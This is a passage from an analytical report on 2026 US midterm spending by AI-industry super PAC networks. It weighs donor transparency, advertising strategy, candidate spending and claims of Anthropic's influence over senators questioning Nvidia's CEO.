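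Anthropic's founders and staff could also have given their own money to the nonprofit. Such gifts would be legal and anonymous, and the company's restriction would not apply to them. There is no evidence that anyone made one, but a gift like that wouldn't appear in the filings, so the share of the PAC's money that came from Anthropic employees is at least the 1% they gave openly.

### The "paper tiger" criticism

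Transformer's April report drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the restriction. It suggested that without Anthropic's money, the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". At the time, the super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million of spending, while Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million.

Later spending figures weaken this claim. By the start of December, Defending Our Values and Jobs and Democracy had reported $26.4 million of independent expenditures between them. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counted $27.9 million from super PACs on the industry's side up to 6 November. The totals were close partly because Leading the Future held back, finishing the election with more than $20 million unspent. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reports that Greg Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million,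 partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

The charge that the network was bluffing about its strength is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it is a large dark money operation. If Anthropic's money stayed out of elections, the network needed other large donors to be strong. The later filings show that it had them, which weakens the charge of bluffing and strengthens the complaint about secrecy.

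### How Leading the Future's disclosure compares

Leading the Future is more open about its donors. It names them, as super PACs must, and it gives money to its nonprofit instead of receiving money from it. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit then channelling money into super PACs. Transformer thought this fit poorly with the group's top policy priority, "Accountability and Transparency".

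Public First Action said its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and it is common in Washington. Transformer also conceded that hidden donors and hidden AI risks are very different dangers. But voters who want to know whether an AI company helped pay for an advertisement can look up Leading the Future's main donors, but not most of Public First's.

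Leading the Future's funding is not fully transparent. The Brockmans give as individuals, which partly separates their money from OpenAI. Transformer reported that Perplexity, a government contractor, had given $100,000 through a technically separate company. Because that money went straight to a super PAC, it raises the question of contractor donations more directly than Anthropic's gifts do.

Sources disagree on the network's total contributions. The Washington Examiner put the total in the filings at $75 million, which is probably right. Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, and subtracting this from $75 million leaves roughly the unspent sum that Gage reported. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm and $25 million from the Brockmans, which adds up to $125 million. That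 sum seems to count the founders' $50 million a second time under the firm's name.

The Campaign Legal Center's list appears in a complaint it filed with the FEC on 5 May 2026 against Leading the Future's two party arms, Think Big and American Mission, over where their money went. About 97% of Think Big's spending had gone to one company, Lantern Production Consultants, and about 94% of American Mission's had gone to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no websites.

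Super PACs must report whom they pay. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two companies were shells that hid the real recipients of more than $10.5 million, such as the firms that made the advertisements. If that is true, Leading the Future's arms broke the law by hiding their suppliers. The Public First network has lawfully hidden most of its donors, whose identities matter more than the suppliers' to voters who want to know who is trying to influence them.

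No FEC complaint against the Public First network had become public by early December 2026. A watchdog raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and DREAM NYC, a super PAC that supported him, but DREAM NYC is not part of the network. The lack of a public complaint is only weak evidence that the network has followed the rules, because outsiders can't see the nonprofit's donors or the terms of their gifts and would have little to base a complaint on.

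## What the advertisements, races and lawmakers' conduct show

The Public First network wants to elect politicians who will regulate AI, but voters could watch its candidate advertisements without learning this. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, studied more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates, with examples from Google's public archive of political advertising. Both AI networks often ran advertisements that didn't mention AI.

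Koltai used two Texas advertisements to show that the network could appear to support Donald Trump or criticise him, depending on whose votes it wanted. Defending Our Values ran one for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Jobs and Democracy ran the other for Colin Allred, a Democrat. Neither advertisement mentioned AI. The same nonprofit had supplied most of both super PACs' money.

Leading the Future did the same. Its Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior".

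A bipartisan network will naturally support people who disagree about Trump, but paying for messages on both sides of a question unrelated to its purpose is harder to defend. Some voters in each party might have reacted differently if they had known the same nonprofit was helping the other side.

Not mentioning AI probably wins votes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's research, describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much one fact would change their vote. But even a much smaller effect would give a campaign good reason to avoid mentioning AI.

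This silence also hides an unpopular position for Leading the Future, whereas the Public First network's position is popular and its silence mostly hides who is paying. The nonprofit was more open in its issue advertisements, such as the one asking viewers to call Josh Gottheimer in support of AI safeguards.

### Whom the PAC supported

Defending Our Values had reported $7.88 million of independent expenditures by 1 December 2026. Transformer lists them by candidate:

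| Candidate | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Support | $1.49 million |
| Celeste Maloy | Support | $998,739 |
| Rhett Marques | Support | $959,908 |
| Alexandra Mealer | Support | $904,612 |
| Scott Singer | Support | $857,426 |
| Kevin Hern | Support | $808,341 |
| John Cowan | Support | $758,576 |
| Daniel Franzese | Oppose | $740,265 |
| Pete Ricketts | Support | $262,625 |
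| Briscoe Cain | Oppose | $98,042 |

These sums are small for national politics, but they can matter a great deal in a primary for an open House seat. The Texas Tribune reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent about $747,000 supporting Gober by late February. That was nearly half of all the advertising for him in the primary, which he won.

Defending Our Values spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the March primary, which sent him to a runoff, and about $1 million more afterwards. His website called for stronger chip export controls, one of Anthropic's published priorities, and supported AI and cryptocurrency development.

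Mealer was a less obvious choice. She told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help write Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", which is close to what Leading the Future wants. Defending Our Values had spent about $234,000 on her by then, and it later spent about $670,000 more. If it was trying to buy commitments, it didn't get the one it would have wanted on preemption. It may have wanted an ally in Congress, or preferred her to her opponents.

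The number of winners the PAC backed is a poor measure of its power, because a PAC can improve its record by supporting people who would have won anyway. On the Democratic side, the network had a prominent success when Representative Valerie Foushee won her primary in North Carolina, and a prominent failure when Alex Bores lost his in New York.

### Primaries and safe seats

Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the midterm primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42%, to support or oppose Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a state legislator, lost to Micah Lasher in June, but told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

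The networks then spent far less on the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and the Public First network $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny. Only about $3 million, or 5% of the two networks' direct spending in the whole campaign, had gone to contested general election races. Much of that went to help Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

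Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This probably explains part of the drop. But in many House districts one party is so dominant that its primary decides the seat, so a group that wants allies and doesn't care which party has the majority would spend most of its money in primaries anyway. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the aim of backing candidates in safe seats might be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members can be enough to stop a law.

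The 5% figure is weak evidence about Defending Our Values in particular, because Leading the Future did most of the general election spending. Defending Our Values had $632,871 left at the end of September, while Leading the Future's network had tens of millions. A spokesman for the Public First network said it was still trying to help "strong advocates for AI regulation", and that Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away".

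### The objection to AI money on either side

Some critics think it doesn't matter which network has the better policy. Public Citizen describes a new type of "corporate supremacist" super PAC that copies the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of rewarding allies and punishing opponents.

The Campaign Legal Center argued in its September case study that when an industry's biggest companies dominate the debate about their own regulation, they drown out everyone else. It pointed to a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. It wants better enforcement of the ban on coordination with candidates and rules that make political money easier to trace. Above all, it wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. Better tracing would affect the Public First network more than Leading the Future, whose main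 donors are already public.

In *AI Is the New AIPAC*, published in The Nation, Andrabi (2026) made the argument from the left. The title refers to the pro-Israel lobby, which has also spent heavily in Democratic primaries. Andrabi's main example was county commissioner Nida Allam's challenge to Foushee. Jobs and Democracy spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee in the final week. The advertisements presented her as a fighter against Trump and ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and never mentioned AI, although Allam wanted a federal ban on new AI data centres and Foushee opposed one.

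Foushee also sat on a commission that House Democrats set up to write a framework for regulating AI. Andrabi saw this as an industry funding the person who was supposed to regulate it. He works for Justice Democrats, which backed Allam, so he isn't neutral. He also called Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC", which is wrong given where Anthropic's own money went and the restriction on it.

Even so, this race is the critics' best example. A network that campaigns for AI regulation helped defeat the candidate who wanted the tougher limit on AI companies, which would have hurt Anthropic because it needs data centres to train and run its models. The network could also have had innocent reasons. It campaigns for transparency, chip controls and state laws, not for a halt to construction, and an incumbent with a role in AI policy would be an attractive ally. The spending alone can't show which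 reasons mattered more.

Houghtaling (2026) raised similar suspicions in the New Republic article *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About*, which discussed super PACs "backed by AI giant Anthropic" in the district of Representative Max Miller, a Republican. Defending Our Values reported no spending for or against Miller. The Intercept's figures also show no general election spending by the Public First network until late October, more than a month after Houghtaling's article appeared. Either the money came from another group or one of the two accounts is wrong.

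Brad Carson and Chris Stewart answer the general objection by saying that lawmakers who want to regulate AI need protection from a richer opponent. That opponent, Leading the Future, did have more election money. Estimates of its funding range from about $75 million to the $125 million that Koltai took from FEC filings. The three Public First super PACs had raised about $30 million by the end of September, not counting transfers among themselves. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm accounted for more than three-quarters of AI money in the congressional races up to mid-March.

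The gap in spending was much smaller than the gap in funding. The two networks had spent about $59 million by 26 October, according to The Intercept. The Public First network's two party super PACs had reported spending $26.4 million by the start of December, so that network probably accounted for a little under half of the total. The unspent money may still have had an effect, because politicians don't know in advance where a super PAC will use it.

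The reply explains the support for Bores, a regulator whom Leading the Future spent millions trying to defeat. It doesn't explain the support for Foushee, whose challenger wanted to restrict the industry more than she did. It also doesn't address the Campaign Legal Center's likely objection that voters are no better off when two groups of AI donors fight over their representatives.

### Does Anthropic "own the Senate"?

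After the election, critics made a much bigger claim, that Anthropic "owned" the Senate. Becker (2026) raised it as a question in *Does Anthropic 'Own the Senate'?*, published on the conservative site RedState on 26 November. A week later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about export controls, and the accusation spread.

The writer Kevin Bass counted 23 senators who questioned Huang and found that 19 of them had received money linked to Anthropic. The Chinese commentator 财精牛哥 (2026) reported Bass's breakdown, compiled from FEC filings and lobbying records, in *爆料！围攻黄仁勋的23位议员，Anthropic收买了19个*. Anthropic employees had given $1,100,940 to 17 of the senators. The company's traditional PAC had given $30,000, and its registered lobbyists $74,800 of their own money.

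The article's headline accuses Anthropic of buying the 19 senators, but its author conceded at the end that no evidence showed money had bought their questions or votes. More than 90% of the total came from employees, who can give for their own reasons. None of it came from Defending Our Values, since a super PAC can't give to candidates. Ricketts is the only one of the 23 on the PAC's spending list.

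In Bass's data, 16 of the 23 senators had sponsored or co-sponsored at least one of five bills on chips and AI that appear in Anthropic's lobbying reports. If the money had bought support, the senators who received none should have been less likely to back the bills. But all four of these senators (Elizabeth Warren, Thom Tillis, Mike Crapo and John Kennedy) had backed at least one, compared with 12 of the 19 who received money. Warren had backed four of the five, as many as anyone on the committee. Four senators are too few to prove that money had no effect, but these numbers don't support the claim that it did.

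The senators also had an obvious reason to be hard on Huang. They were asking about chips smuggled into China, Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described tough questions from both parties. Warren, who had received nothing, accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by "putting America's national security at risk".

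Anthropic's influence in Washington is growing. It spent about $5.5 million on federal lobbying in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, and in the second quarter it spent more than Nvidia. But its results in Congress don't suggest that it owns the Senate. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, as part of the annual defence bill. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a long Chinese article hostile to Anthropic, reports that negotiators removed the measure in December after Nvidia and the White House objected. The Senate had therefore supported chip controls before the Public First network existed, and its support was not enough to keep them in the bill.

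### Pete Ricketts and the order of events

Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, is the best test of whether the PAC's money changes what lawmakers do. He is a leading supporter of chip controls, and the PAC spent money on his re-election. At the hearing, he told Huang that he didn't believe a word Huang said.

Sleepy wrote that Ricketts chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on chip exports on 2 December 2025. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, testified and urged Congress to stop Nvidia's H200 chips from going to China. Two days later, Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would keep existing limits on chip sales to China in place for 30 months.

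Defending Our Values registered only nine days before the bill appeared. Public First Action sent its super PACs almost no money until mid-February 2026, so the PAC could hardly have paid for much of its $262,625 in support for Ricketts before then. Ricketts had taken his position at least two months earlier.

This order of events makes it very unlikely that the advertisements caused the bill. Ricketts could have expected a reward, since politicians knew that AI money was coming, but Anthropic hadn't yet announced any gift to the network, and $262,625 is a small sum for a Senate candidate. Any influence Anthropic had more plausibly came through Chhabra's testimony, though a chairman who already favours chip controls would probably invite witnesses who agree with him anyway.

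Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI super PACs on both sides were trying to "elect kindred spirits", not to persuade opponents. That describes the Ricketts case well. Supporting an ally can still change policy by helping to keep someone in office who might otherwise lose.

Heavy spending may also affect politicians who receive none of it. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, thought it would make lawmakers listen to the industry and perhaps fear angering it. This effect would be hard to find in a list of donations, because the lawmakers influenced might not appear there.

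The evidence of a changed vote would be much stronger if a senator had opposed chip controls and begun to support them after the PAC bought advertisements. Representative Brian Mast, whom critics also often cite, doesn't fit that description either. He introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block advanced chip sales to China, in December 2025. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, three weeks before Anthropic announced its first gift. Public First Action did not include him in its $15 million campaign for Republicans until July 2026, and he co-signed a letter demanding that Huang answer questions in private that November.
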